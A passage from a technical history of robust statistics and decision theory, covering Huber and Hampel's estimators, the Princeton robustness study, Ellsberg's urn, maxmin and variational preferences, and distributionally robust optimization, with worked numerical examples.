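The last two terms do not involve ψ, so minimizing the variance means bringing ψ as close as possible to (s − a)/d. The closest function between −c and c is (s − a)/d cut off at those limits. The constants a and d must be chosen so that this function satisfies the two conditions on ψ.

When the parameter is the centre of a normal distribution with variance 1, s is the distance x and a = 0 by symmetry, so the solution is Huber's ψ. A cut-off of k corresponds to the bound c = k/(2Φ(k) − 1), so k = 1.40 gives c = 1.67. No location M-estimator has a γ* below the median's 1.25.

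Huber's and Hampel's solutions agree partly because of the form of the worst-case variance. For a non-decreasing ψ, the largest variance under symmetric contamination is V/(1 − ε) + εγ*²/(1 − ε)², where V is the variance when all the errors are normal. An estimator that minimizes this sum must have the smallest V among those with no larger γ*, so it also solves Hampel's problem. Users of Hampel's method choose c instead of Huber's ε, which may be easier because one wild reading among n shifts the estimate by at most roughly c/n standard deviations.

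### Lifetimes and regression

Hampel's derivation used the normal location model only in its final step. Huber's 1964 argument depended throughout on symmetric errors, and his exact theory of 1968 depended on estimates that shift with the data. Many parametric models have neither feature.

Suppose a laboratory wants the mean life θ of a type of lamp, and lifetimes follow an exponential distribution. The score is proportional to x/θ − 1. Cutting it off at 2, after the correction a, leads to the estimate that solves

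average of min(xᵢ, 2.95θ) = 0.95θ.

A lamp counts for at most 2.95 times the mean life, and the factor of 0.95 allows for the lifetimes that the cap shortens. If the model is correct, the asymptotic variance is 9 percent above that of the sample mean. However, one false record can shift the estimate by only about 2.5θ/n.

In regression, Hampel's approach reveals a weakness in Huber's estimator. An observation's influence is proportional to ψ of its residual multiplied by its predictor values. Because ψ is bounded, an outlying response has limited influence, but extreme predictor values can still make an observation's influence arbitrarily large. Preventing this requires an extra weight that reduces the effect of such observations.

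### Stability at the model and around it

Huber objected that Hampel's problem concerns only the limiting case ε = 0. An estimator with bounded influence at the model can still be unstable in a neighbourhood of it, and Huber pointed to examples among L-estimators, which are weighted averages of the sorted observations.

One such case is an estimator that gives the reading at each normal quantile y a weight proportional to 1/(1 + y²). Under the normal distribution its influence function is proportional to arctan x, and γ* is 2.40, so one percent of bad readings should cause a bias of at most about 0.024. But the highest 1 percent of the readings always has a total weight of 0.0019. If those readings lie 1,000 standard deviations away, the estimate moves by 1.9. This shift grows without limit as they move farther out, and the estimator's breakdown point is zero. Hampel treated the breakdown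 point as a separate requirement, which this estimator would fail, and Huber thought checking it was the least one should do.

Huber-Carol, in a thesis of 1970, and later Rieder developed a theory between the two approaches. They let the contamination shrink as the sample grows, with ε = r/√n for a fixed r. The largest bias, about εγ*, then shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, and n times the largest mean squared error approaches

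V + r²γ*².

This is again a minimax problem, but it has no symmetry restriction and uses Hampel's two quantities. With 100 readings and 5 percent contamination, r is 0.5. The expression then equals 1.96 for the median and 1.74 for Huber's estimator with k = 1.40. Its smallest value is 1.64, at k = 0.86.

Huber found this approach conceptually more satisfying than a bound at the model. For location, it produces a sequence of estimates, each optimal in a definite sense at its sample size. He wrote that he hoped the same would hold in other models, but he knew of no way to check.

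### The Princeton study

In 1970–71 Hampel, Huber and Peter Bickel were at Princeton with Tukey. Just before Christmas, David Andrews proposed that they compare robust estimators by simulation, which they had until early June to do. Huber recalled that most of them would have preferred to study regression. They chose instead to study estimates of the location of a single sample, because they thought they understood that problem well enough to finish in time.

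They compared 68 estimators in about 40 situations, which combined some 20 error distributions with samples of 5, 10, 20 or 40 readings, most often 20. The distributions ranged from the normal to ones with very heavy tails. Huber had to persuade Tukey to include Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which Tukey considered too close to the normal to be worth including. A few months later a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution's tails were too long to be of practical interest.

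Hampel reports that estimators which limit the influence of distant readings, such as Huber's and the trimmed means, did quite well. But when distant outliers were possible, they were needlessly less efficient than M-estimators whose ψ returns to zero, several of which Hampel had designed. In one of these, a reading's influence grows in proportion to its distance from the centre, as in the mean, up to 2.5 units. It then stays constant up to 4.5 units and falls steadily to zero at 9.5. A unit is the median absolute distance from the median.

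The study had left out the old practice of rejecting outliers and averaging the rest, so Bickel, Hampel and Huber tested that practice in 1972. When the bad readings were far from the others, the rejection rules did about as well as the best robust estimators. The rules did considerably worse than those estimators when the distribution had somewhat more probability than the normal at moderate distances from the center, where good and bad readings are hard to separate.

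The benefit of letting ψ return to zero depends on how often very distant readings occur, so the study's ranking of estimators depended partly on which distributions the group included. In the 1970s, many statisticians under Tukey's influence came to use "robustness" to mean good performance over a wide range of heavy-tailed distributions. Huber objected to this change and continued to use the word to mean stability near a parametric model.

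Whether a statistician uses a robust estimator often matters more than which one. Hampel reanalysed ten differences in hours of sleep under two drugs, which Student had used in 1908 to illustrate the t-test. Nine of the differences lie between 0.0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, whereas the median is 1.30, a Huber-type estimate is 1.38, Hampel's descending estimate is 1.29, and the mean without the outlier is 1.24. The 95 percent confidence interval based on the mean runs from 0.70 to 2.46. The interval based on a 20 percent trimmed mean is about half as long, running from 0.87 to 1.79.

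### Box, Berger and the robust model

At a workshop in April 1978, George Box told Tukey that he had invented the term "robust" and could define it as he pleased. Box thought statisticians should achieve robustness by choosing a suitable model, not by tampering with the data through trimming or Winsorizing. He did not explain how to choose the model. Huber thought the exchange profound as well as facetious. He reasoned that a Bayes procedure is by definition optimal for its model, so if the procedure is unstable, the fault must lie in the model.

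James Berger accepted that the prior and the likelihood are inaccurate and worked out the range of conclusions they allow. Suppose the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and four readings with the same variance average 10. The most probable value of θ given the data is then 8, the average of the four readings and one imaginary reading at 0. If the prior is instead Huber's least informative density for ε = 0.05, which has heavier tails, the most probable value is 9.65. The two priors are nearly identical around 0, so the conclusion depends heavily on the tails, which few people could specify with confidence.

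Huber agreed that such an analysis can reveal outliers or a conflict between the prior and the data. If the range of conclusions is narrow, any model within the uncertainty will do. If it is wide, the statistician needs a robust model, which the analysis does not supply. He asked why the statistician should not choose a robust model from the start.

His proposal uses the equation for the most probable θ,

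α′(θ)/α(θ) + Σ f′(xᵢ, θ)/f(xᵢ, θ) = 0,

where α is the prior density, f is the density of a reading, and primes denote derivatives with respect to θ. The prior enters like one more observation. To keep any uncertain piece of evidence from having an "overriding influence", every term should have a bound, and the bounds should be as small as is feasible. The least informative distributions ordinarily achieve this, so Huber recommended choosing the prior and the likelihood with the smallest Fisher information within their ranges of uncertainty.

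For a location parameter, the resulting posterior distribution also reflects the estimate's precision reasonably well. With ε = 0.05 and perfectly normal readings, n times the posterior variance approaches 1.19. The corresponding figure for the estimate's actual variance is 1.05, and the minimax guarantee is 1.256.

Box and Huber could therefore arrive at the same density. A strict Bayesian may still object that a model should express someone's beliefs, and that Huber chose this one for its effect on the answer. The objection is weaker here than against Wald's prior for a proportion, because the least informative density plausibly describes real errors, while Wald's prior changed with the planned sample size.

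### Huber's problem inside a Bayesian one

Fisher information also measures how hard a prior makes an estimation problem. In *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, Koenker and Gu (2026) consider many observations, each normal with variance 1 around its own mean θᵢ. The means come from a distribution G, and the resulting distribution of the observations is F, with density f. Under squared error, the best estimate of the mean behind an observation x is x + f′(x)/f(x).

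For any correction g, the average risk of x + g(x) is 1 + 2E(g′) + E(g²). If g = f′/f, then E(g²) is the Fisher information I(F). Differentiating gives E(g′) = E(f″/f) − E(g²), and E(f″/f) is zero because f″ integrates to zero. The Bayes risk is therefore

1 − 2I(F) + I(F) = 1 − I(F).

For example, if G is normal with variance 1, F has variance 2 and information ½, so the Bayes risk is ½.

The worst prior is thus the one that gives F the least information. If the statistician allows a fraction ε of the prior to be contaminated, finding the worst case is almost the problem Huber solved in 1964, except that the contamination affects the means, so normal noise blurs it in the observed data. Colin Mallows posed this version in 1978. Koenker and Gu solve it numerically and find that the worst contamination is concentrated at separate points, with probabilities that fall almost exponentially. Ignoring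 the blur gives Huber's density and a much simpler rule.

With a normal prior of variance 1 and ε = 0.05, the simpler rule halves every observation up to 1.98 in size and moves larger ones towards zero by 0.99. Its average risk is 0.53 if the prior is right, compared with 0.50 for halving everything. Its risk never exceeds 1.98, whereas halving everything has a risk of 6.5 at θ = 5. Efron and Morris had proposed rules of this form to keep estimates for exceptional individuals from being pulled too far towards the average.

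The simpler rule can also do badly, because Huber's density need not correspond to any prior. For means between −1 and 1, modifying the minimax estimate tanh x with Huber's density raises its largest risk from about 0.45 to more than 0.62.

Koenker and Gu also apply Huber's density to the noise. In one simulation, 90 percent of the means were 0 and the rest were 3, and a fifth of the noise had three times the usual standard deviation. Estimating the prior from the data while assuming normal noise gave a mean squared error of 0.96. Using Huber's density with ε = 0.1 reduced it to 0.69. When all the noise was normal, the same change raised the error from 0.35 to 0.43.

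These two kinds of protection require opposite treatments of an extreme observation. A statistician who doubts the prior should leave the observation mostly alone, since its mean may be exceptional, while one who doubts the noise should shrink it further, since it may be a bad reading. Neither can tell from a single observation which treatment is right, and Koenker and Gu note that combining the two methods still requires a delicate choice about how much to allow for each.

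### Huber's doubts about optimal procedures

By 2009 Huber counted robustness and Stein's improved estimates of several means as the two main successes of decision theory. But he warned that optimal robust procedures are prone to the same pitfalls as the classical ones they were meant to replace.

One pitfall is a careless translation of an idea into mathematics. An old example by Hodges estimates a normal mean by the sample mean x̄, but halves it whenever it is within n^(−1/4) of zero. For every fixed θ this is asymptotically at least as good as x̄, and at θ = 0 its variance is a quarter as large. But with 10,000 readings and θ = 0.05, its mean squared error is 6.5 times that of x̄. At any sample size there is some θ where it does badly, but the usual definition of asymptotic efficiency does not reflect this because it takes the limit separately for each θ. Huber therefore required the limit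 to hold uniformly over θ.

Huber also criticized improving one property at the expense of the rest, and his main example was the breakdown point. Suppose an experiment with four predictors has equal numbers of observations at the five corners of its range. Minimizing the sum of absolute residuals then breaks down when about 10 percent of the observations are bad, and no method can do better. If the positions are very slightly irregular, some methods reach nearly 50 percent. They do so by giving more weight to values extrapolated from distant corners than to the observations made at the corner itself, which makes them sensitive to errors as small as rounding. Huber concluded that a high breakdown point does not make a regression method robust. He thought it as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50 percent as to use a method with one below 5 percent.

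He still valued optimality results because they show what is achievable under ideal conditions and whether a given procedure can be improved. But he considered optimal procedures, as a rule, "too dangerous to be used in untempered form". He offered no fixed rules for tempering them and thought that compromise and judgement were unavoidable. For anyone who insisted on a mathematical method, he recommended minimizing Fisher information within a range of uncertainty whose width the user chooses subjectively.

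## From robust statistics to decision criteria for ambiguity, 1961 to the present

Wald and Huber recommended that statisticians who do not know a distribution use worst-case expectations. Economists came to much the same criterion by asking whether people who face an unknown probability act as if they had assigned it a number. Savage's axioms of 1954 imply that a rational person does. The best-known evidence that people do not always behave this way comes from their choices between bets on an urn.

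### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A winning bet on one ball drawn from the urn pays $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

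Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred I to II and IV to III. No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first requires P(red) > P(black), while the second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red).

The two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays, which is nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a payoff common to both bets in a pair should not affect the choice between them. The only one of Milnor's axioms that minimax violates is closely related to this principle.

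The lowest expected payoff over all possible compositions of the urn is $33 for bets I and III, $0 for II and $67 for IV, so ranking the bets by this value gives both common choices. Ellsberg nevertheless wrote that people who made these choices were not "minimaxing", by which he meant judging each bet by its worst outcome. That criterion ranks all four bets equally, since each pays nothing on at least one colour. Hurwicz's rule also ranks them equally, because they have the same best outcome as well. The worst-case expectation distinguishes the two bets in each choice because it averages over the draw and takes the worst case only over the composition of the urn.

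Ellsberg's evidence was mostly informal answers to hypothetical questions, many of them from colleagues. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Savage was among those who violated them and, on reflection, wanted to keep doing so. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, described such behaviour as ubiquitous.

### Confidence in a best guess

Ellsberg did not think that people look only at the worst case. His rule scores each bet by

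ρ × (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff over the reasonable distributions),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures confidence in the estimate. Suppose the best estimate gives each colour a probability of 1/3, every composition seems reasonable, and the prize has a utility of 6.

| Bet | Best estimate | Lowest | Score, ρ = 1/4 | Score, ρ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
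| I | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| II | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| III | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| IV | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ellsberg credited the idea to Hodges and Lehmann's compromise of 1952. If the parameter is the composition of the urn, his rule is the weighted form of that compromise, which allows for a contaminated prior. He extended it by letting the person dismiss some compositions as unreasonable and by making ρ rise as evidence accumulates. The score is also a worst-case expectation over a smaller set of distributions. The probability of black ranges from 1/12 to 7/12 when ρ = 1/4, but only from 1/4 to 5/12 when ρ = 3/4.

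The rule predicts how much chance of winning a person will give up to avoid an unknown probability. With r red balls beside the other 60, the person still prefers red to black as long as r is greater than 30ρ. This requires at least 8 red balls when ρ is 1/4 and at least 23 when it is 3/4. Many of Ellsberg's respondents still chose red after he removed one red ball, so their ρ was below 29/30.

A Bayesian would call this double counting, since the best estimate already gives the unfavourable compositions their proper weight. Ellsberg's imagined respondent answers that the estimate rests on very little evidence, and that the rule leads to bets whose expected payoff depends less on that estimate. The rule never selects a dominated act, but it favours familiar actions over new ones, because the probabilities that matter for an innovation are usually harder to judge. Ellsberg left open whether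 favouring the familiar in this way is wise.

### What replaces the independence axiom

Later work moved from describing such choices to deriving a rule from axioms. An act assigns to each state of the world a lottery with known probabilities, and a person can mix acts by tossing a coin. The standard independence axiom requires that a person prefers f to g exactly when they prefer αf + (1 − α)h to αg + (1 − α)h, for every act h and every α between 0 and 1.

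The common choices in the urn violate the independence axiom. Let f be the bet on red, g the bet on black and h the bet on yellow, with a fair coin for the mixing. The mixture of black and yellow wins with probability 1/3, whatever the urn's composition. The mixture of red and yellow wins with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, depending on the composition. Mixing in the bet on yellow therefore hedges a bet on black but not a bet on red.

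Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, therefore required independence only where hedging is impossible. Two acts are comonotonic if there are never two states such that one act is better in the first and the other act is better in the second. If independence holds among comonotonic acts, and the preferences are also complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, the person behaves as if maximizing a Choquet expected utility. This uses a set function v that gives larger events at least as much weight as smaller ones and the whole state space a weight of 1, but need not be additive. For non-negative utilities the value of an act f is

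∫ v(u(f) > t) dt, with t running from 0 upwards.

For the urn, let v(E) be the lowest probability of event E. An act that pays 100 on red, 60 on black and 0 on yellow is worth 60 × v(red or black) + 40 × v(red) = 33.3. In 1987 Gilboa derived the same kind of representation without lotteries, by weakening the sure-thing principle.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published in final form in 1989, used simpler axioms:

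- The preferences are complete and transitive.
- Independence holds whenever h is a constant act, one that gives the same lottery in every state (certainty independence).
- Small enough changes in a mixture do not reverse a strict preference (continuity).
- An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall (monotonicity).
- If f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as f (uncertainty aversion).

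These hold exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probabilities such that the person ranks acts by

min over P in C of ∫ u(f) dP.

Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, C is unique.

The proof uses the value I(a) that the person assigns to a list a of utilities, one for each state. Certainty independence implies that I(a + k) = I(a) + k for any constant k, and that I(ta) = t I(a) for positive t. With uncertainty aversion as well, I(a + b) is at least I(a) + I(b). For every list b there is then a probability P_b under which the expected value of b equals I(b) and the expected value of any other list a is at least I(a). Together these probabilities generate C. The proof of Wald's complete class theorem uses the same geometric argument.

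A constant act is comonotonic with every other act, so certainty independence is weaker than Schmeidler's axiom. The two theories agree when v is convex, the dual of Huber and Strassen's 2-alternating condition, and C contains every probability compatible with v. Ellsberg's urn satisfies this, but the factory with two machines does not. In the factory, grades 1 and 2 each have probability λ/2, grades 3 and 4 each have (1 − λ)/2, and λ is unknown. An act that pays 2 for grade 1, 1 for grades 3 and 4, and nothing for grade 2 has an expected payoff of 1 for every λ, so its maxmin value is 1. The Choquet integral with the lowest probabilities gives it only ½, because it uses the lowest probability of each event separately and so does not account for the way the risks in this act offset each other.

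### What came from Wald, and what only looks like Huber

Wald took the set of distributions as given and proposed the minimax rule, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler derived both from axioms about preferences. They quoted Wald's 1950 remark that a minimax solution seems reasonable when the prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it, and concluded that their axioms imply Wald's criterion.

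This holds only in a limited sense. The axioms imply that some set represents the person's choices, but not that it matches the distributions a statistician has reason to consider. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that the derived set is purely subjective. In the urn example, someone whose set puts the probability of black between 1/4 and 5/12 satisfies every axiom, and so does someone who is certain that it is 1/3.

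*Objective and Subjective Rationality* also uses the set of priors to define when a person can make a case to others for f over g, which requires f to have the higher expected utility under every prior. When neither option passes this test, the person compares their lowest expected utilities over the same set. The test ranks neither pair of bets in the urn, because the bet that includes black is better if there are more than 30 black balls and worse if there are fewer. It resembles Wald's comparison of risk functions, which leaves most pairs of procedures unranked.

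Gilboa and Schmeidler cite Wald's book, Ellsberg, and Huber and Strassen's 1973 paper, which they credit with using the Choquet integral in testing. The published version of their paper adds Hurwicz's 1951 abstract. Neither version cites Huber's 1964 paper, and Ellsberg cites Hodges and Lehmann but not Wald. These citations document the influence of Wald, and of Huber and Strassen, on maxmin expected utility. The theory also resembles Huber's theory of location, but these papers do not show that Huber's theory influenced it. There were surely informal links as well. Armstrong notes that statistical decision theory and microeconomic theory developed in parallel, with some of the same people working on both.

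The Huber–Strassen theorem from robust statistics also made maxmin utility easier to use. Schied (2003), in *Optimal investments for robust utility functionals in complete market models*, considered an investor who maximizes the lowest expected utility of final wealth over a set of probabilities, in a market where trading can produce any payoff. If the set has a least favourable member relative to the probability used to price assets, the investor should maximize expected utility under that member, which is the same for every utility function. Such a member exists under the conditions of the Huber–Strassen theorem.

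Schied also solved a case outside that theorem. Suppose a share has a volatility of 20 percent, cash earns no interest, and the share's expected growth could be anything from 2 to 8 percent a year. The investor should act as if it were 2 percent. With logarithmic utility, this means keeping half of the wealth in the share (0.02/0.2²). If the range included zero, the investor should hold none. An observer who saw only these trades could take the investor for a Bayesian who expected 2 percent growth. But if the same investor owed someone the share's future price and could not trade, the worst case would be 8 percent, so no single forecast explains both cases.

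### Penalties in place of a boundary

A set has a sharp edge. A distribution just inside it counts fully, and one just outside it does not count at all. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control from engineering into economics, instead let every distribution count but charged for its distance from a reference model P. Their multiplier criterion is

min over Q of { E_Q(u) + θ KL(Q‖P) } = −θ log E_P(e^(−u/θ)),

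where KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(dQ/dP)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and θ is positive. To see why the two sides are equal, let P* be the distribution that reweights P in proportion to e^(−u/θ). Substituting its density turns the expression in braces into θ KL(Q‖P*) − θ log E_P(e^(−u/θ)). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the minimum is at Q = P*.

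Take a bet that gives a utility of 100 on heads and 0 on tails, with a fair coin as the reference model.

| θ | Probability of heads under P* | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.475 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 0.269 | 38.0 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 6.9 |

The value approaches the ordinary expectation of 50 as θ grows and the worst outcome, 0, as θ shrinks, so this criterion ranges from expected utility to the kind of caution that Ellsberg meant by minimaxing.

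With one reference model, the formula is equivalent to expected utility with the more cautious utility −e^(−u/θ). Whether it can produce the common choices in Ellsberg's urn depends on how the modeller divides uncertainty into states and lotteries. If the states are the three colours, the formula obeys the sure-thing principle and therefore cannot produce those choices. It can produce them if the states are the urn's possible compositions and the draw is a known lottery within each. Suppose P gives equal probability to the 60 balls that are not red being all black or all yellow, the prize has a utility of 100, and θ = 100. Bets I to IV are then worth 33.3, 27.9, 61.2 and 66.7, which matches the common preference for I over II and IV over III.

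The multiplier criterion also breaks certainty independence, because the size of the stakes matters. With θ = 100, the coin bet is worth 38.0, less than a sure 40. Mixing each option with a 90 percent chance of getting nothing makes the bet worth 4.9 and the sure option worth 4, a reversal that maxmin expected utility never allows.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini covered both criteria in 2006 with variational preferences, which rank acts by

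min over Q of { E_Q(u) + c(Q) }.

Setting the penalty c to zero inside a set of distributions and infinity outside it gives maxmin expected utility, and setting c(Q) = θ KL(Q‖P) gives the multiplier criterion. Both satisfy a weaker form of certainty independence. When two acts are mixed with the same constant act, replacing that constant act with another cannot change their ranking, though the axiom allows the ranking to change with the mixing weight.

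### Several models, all of them doubtful

Maxmin expected utility takes a set of models seriously but makes no allowance for error in all of them at once, while the multiplier criterion allows for error around a single model. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues combined the two. Their decision maker has a set 𝒬 of models with some substantive motivation, such as rival climate models, and fears that none is correct. The criterion, in the paper that Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues first drafted in 2019 and published in June 2025, is

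min over all p of { E_p(u) + min over q in 𝒬 of c(p, q) },

where c(p, q) is zero only when p = q. Distributions outside 𝒬 form a "protective belt" that matters less with distance. With c = λ KL(p‖q), the value becomes the minimum over 𝒬 of −λ log E_q(e^(−u/λ)).

If the models put the chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst expectation of the coin bet is 40. The new criterion gives 38.8 with λ = 1,000 and 29.1 with λ = 100. The lower value is as if the chance of heads could fall to about 0.20 and a penalty were then added to the expectation. The criterion also reproduces the common choices in Ellsberg's urn, because it can represent uncertainty about the urn's composition by a set of models.

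The axioms use two rankings. The first contains the comparisons that hold under every model after allowing for error, and it may be incomplete. The second governs actual choices. It follows the first wherever the first ranks the options, and otherwise prefers a sure payoff. If the first ranking satisfies full certainty independence, the criterion reduces to the worst expectation over 𝒬, so fear of misspecification requires the weaker axiom. Unlike Gilboa and Schmeidler's approach, this one takes 𝒬 as given, which is closer to Wald and arguably more useful to someone who already has models and wants advice.

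Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, applied this criterion to statistics, with a surprising result. The set 𝒬 pairs one likelihood, possibly wrong, with every possible prior. The best procedure δ then minimizes

max over θ of E_θ[e^(L(θ, δ)/λ)],

where L is the loss. This is Wald's problem with a loss function that exaggerates large errors. In large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate remains optimal for any λ, provided that the loss depends symmetrically on the error and is bounded. Adusumilli's leading example is a regulator who has to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial in Pennsylvania. The regulator should approve it if the estimated effect is positive, however much she doubts that Pennsylvania is typical.

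For a single normal reading X with mean θ and variance 1, the tilted risk of estimating θ by X under squared error is E_θ[e^((X − θ)²/λ)]. When λ is above 2, this equals 1/√(1 − 2/λ) for every θ, so the tilted risk is constant, as the ordinary risk is. When λ is 2 or less, the tilted risk is infinite, which is one reason for the bounded loss.

Adusumilli's theory protects against different errors from Huber's, which explains why it seems to contradict his advice to avoid the sample mean, the maximum likelihood estimate under normal errors. Any distribution with infinite variance has an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from a normal one, so Adusumilli's penalty excludes the most extreme contamination in Huber's neighbourhoods. The penalty also applies to the joint distribution of the whole sample. If a fixed fraction of independent readings is bad, the divergence grows in proportion to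 the sample size and eventually becomes prohibitive. The result therefore gives a laboratory worried about misread digits no reason to return to the mean. It does weaken the argument, common in applied economics, that doubts about a model are enough to justify a less efficient estimator.

### When new information reverses the plan

All these criteria raise a problem of timing. Wald's statistician chooses a complete procedure before seeing the data. Someone with a set of priors might instead wait for the data, update every prior by Bayes' rule, and then choose the act with the best worst case. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions.

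Suppose a yellow ball from Ellsberg's urn pays $100 regardless, and someone who learns that the ball is not yellow can then bet on red or black. Planning to bet on red is equivalent to bet III, and planning to bet on black is equivalent to bet IV. Before the draw, black is the better plan, with a worst-case expectation of $67 against $33 for red.

Now the news arrives that the ball is not yellow. If the prior probability of black is b, the updated probability of red is

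(1/3) / (1/3 + b).

Since b can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the updated probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case expectation is now $33 for red and $0 for black, so the person switches to red. This happens because yellow had served as a hedge for black, and the news removed it. Someone who foresees the switch would pay up to $33 not to hear the news.

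In estimation the damage can be much greater. For a single normal reading X with variance 1 and a mean between −1 and 1, the minimax estimate tanh X has a largest risk of about 0.45. A statistician who instead updates every possible prior separately does much worse. A prior that puts all its probability on one value does not change when updated, and the set still includes such a prior for every value from −1 to 1. The minimax estimate after the data is therefore 0 whatever the value of X, and its largest risk is 1.

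The simplest reply is to keep to the original plan. This suits a laboratory that can fix its procedure in advance, and Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues likewise treat their investor's problem as a commitment made at the start. But the person who bets on black after hearing "not yellow" does so because of what yellow would have paid. If yellow had paid nothing, the same person, given the same news, would have planned to bet on red. Many economists find it odd that a payoff which can no longer occur should determine the bet. Others accept this as a consequence of following a consistent plan.

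Another reply restricts the set of priors. In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed that the set be rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of an allowed probability for the news with an allowed distribution after the news. The person's later choice then matches the plan. In the urn, "not yellow" has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and so does red after that news. Combining these freely lets the overall probability of red run from 1/9 to 1, although the person knows that a third of the balls are red. Over this larger set, the worst expectation is $33 for bet III and $0 for bet IV. The person now plans to choose red and does so, but the set ignores known facts about the urn, and the theory no longer explains one of the choices it was meant to explain. Rectangular sets make more sense where the probabilities at each stage are separately unknown.

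Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, changes the update rule instead. Each distribution keeps its probabilities for the remaining outcomes, without rescaling them to sum to 1, and also keeps the expected payoff from the outcomes ruled out. After "not yellow", black scores 100b + 100(2/3 − b), or 67 for every b, while red can score as little as 33, so the agent still chooses black, as originally planned.

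### The choice of the set

A Bayesian may accept the mathematics and still ask how the set of probability distributions was chosen. In the urn, the number of balls determines it, but few practical problems come with such clear limits. Someone who cannot defend 1/3 as the probability of black can hardly defend 1/4 and 5/12 as its limits any better. Ellsberg answered that the worst reasonable expectation can look almost like a fact, whereas a best guess may change almost hourly. His answer is convincing where the limits are physical or legal, but much less so where they are guesses.

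The limits also affect a bet's value more than they would for a Bayesian. In the coin bet, lowering the bottom limit from 0.4 to 0.35 cuts the worst expectation by 5. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the range would lower the value by only 2.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof that the set is unique does not help in choosing the limits, because it recovers the set from the choices of someone whose preferences are already settled.

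A penalty avoids the sharp limits but requires a value for λ. Adusumilli's result removes that requirement for some large-sample problems, but not for decisions in general. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also consider a version that puts a prior on the models and averages their penalized values. With equal weights on 0.4 and 0.6 and λ = 100, the coin bet is worth 38.4 instead of 29.1. They interpret the weight on a model as the degree of belief that it is the best available approximation, rather than the usual probability that it is true, since all the models may be wrong.

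## Corrupted data and shifted distributions: robust estimation and optimization since 2000

In Huber's problem, the statistician wants to learn about the distribution of the good data when some of the data are bad. Distributionally robust optimization, which grew quickly in operations research after 2000, treats the data as sound but allows that the distribution may be different when a decision takes effect. For example, a bank with accurate records of last year's loans may face different borrowers next year.

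Robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization both consider the worst case over a set of distributions, but Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that the two fields lead to completely different types of estimator.

### One extreme reading, treated in two ways

The technician's five gauge readings, 207, 212, 215, 221 and 320 nm, have a mean of 235. Suppose the weights wᵢ on the readings can vary, as long as they add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/4. An estimate T then has the weighted squared error

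Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − T)².

A statistician who suspects a bad reading can choose the weights and T together to minimize this error. If the worry is instead that conditions will change, the statistician can choose T to minimize the largest error the weights could produce.

| Weights | Weight on 320 | Reading with no weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | none | 235 |
| Most favourable | 0 | 320 | 213.75 |
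| Most harmful | 0.25 | 221 | 238.5 |

The last two rows use the same set of weights, but the extreme reading disappears in one and gains influence in the other. Which estimate is sensible depends on where the 320 came from. Here it was a misreading of 220, and the mean with the correct value would have been 215, so dropping it works well. If the five numbers were a shop's daily sales, the 320 would be a real day's sales, and such days might become more frequent, so anyone planning for a change in demand should take it into account.

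Blanchet and colleagues describe estimators from robust statistics as optimistic in this sense, and report that even the median has this form. Let the weights be any positive numbers whose reciprocals add up to n², without requiring the weights to add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ|xᵢ − T|)² ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − T)² × Σ 1/wᵢ.

The most favourable weights make the two sides equal, so the smallest weighted error is the square of the average absolute error. This error is smallest when T is the median.

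Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference between robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization by the order of moves. In robust statistics, the data are already corrupted when the statistician sees them, so Nature has moved and the statistician can try to undo the damage. In distributionally robust optimization, the distribution changes after the decision, so the statistician has to prepare for the worst. This helps, but the order of moves cannot be the whole explanation, because Huber's 1964 problem has a saddle point and its value is the same whoever moves first. The more basic difference is that the clean distribution determines the loss in Huber's problem, while the altered one determines it in distributionally robust optimization.

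### Sets built from moments and from divergences

A distributionally robust decision a minimizes

sup over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[L(a, X)],

where 𝒰 is the set of distributions that might apply. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place this criterion between two older ones. Stochastic programming, from 1955, minimizes expected loss under a single distribution, which is seldom known. Robust optimization, from 1973, minimizes the loss in the worst outcome, which can be far too cautious. Kuhn and colleagues credit Scarf's stock problem of 1958 as the pioneering use of the worst expectation.

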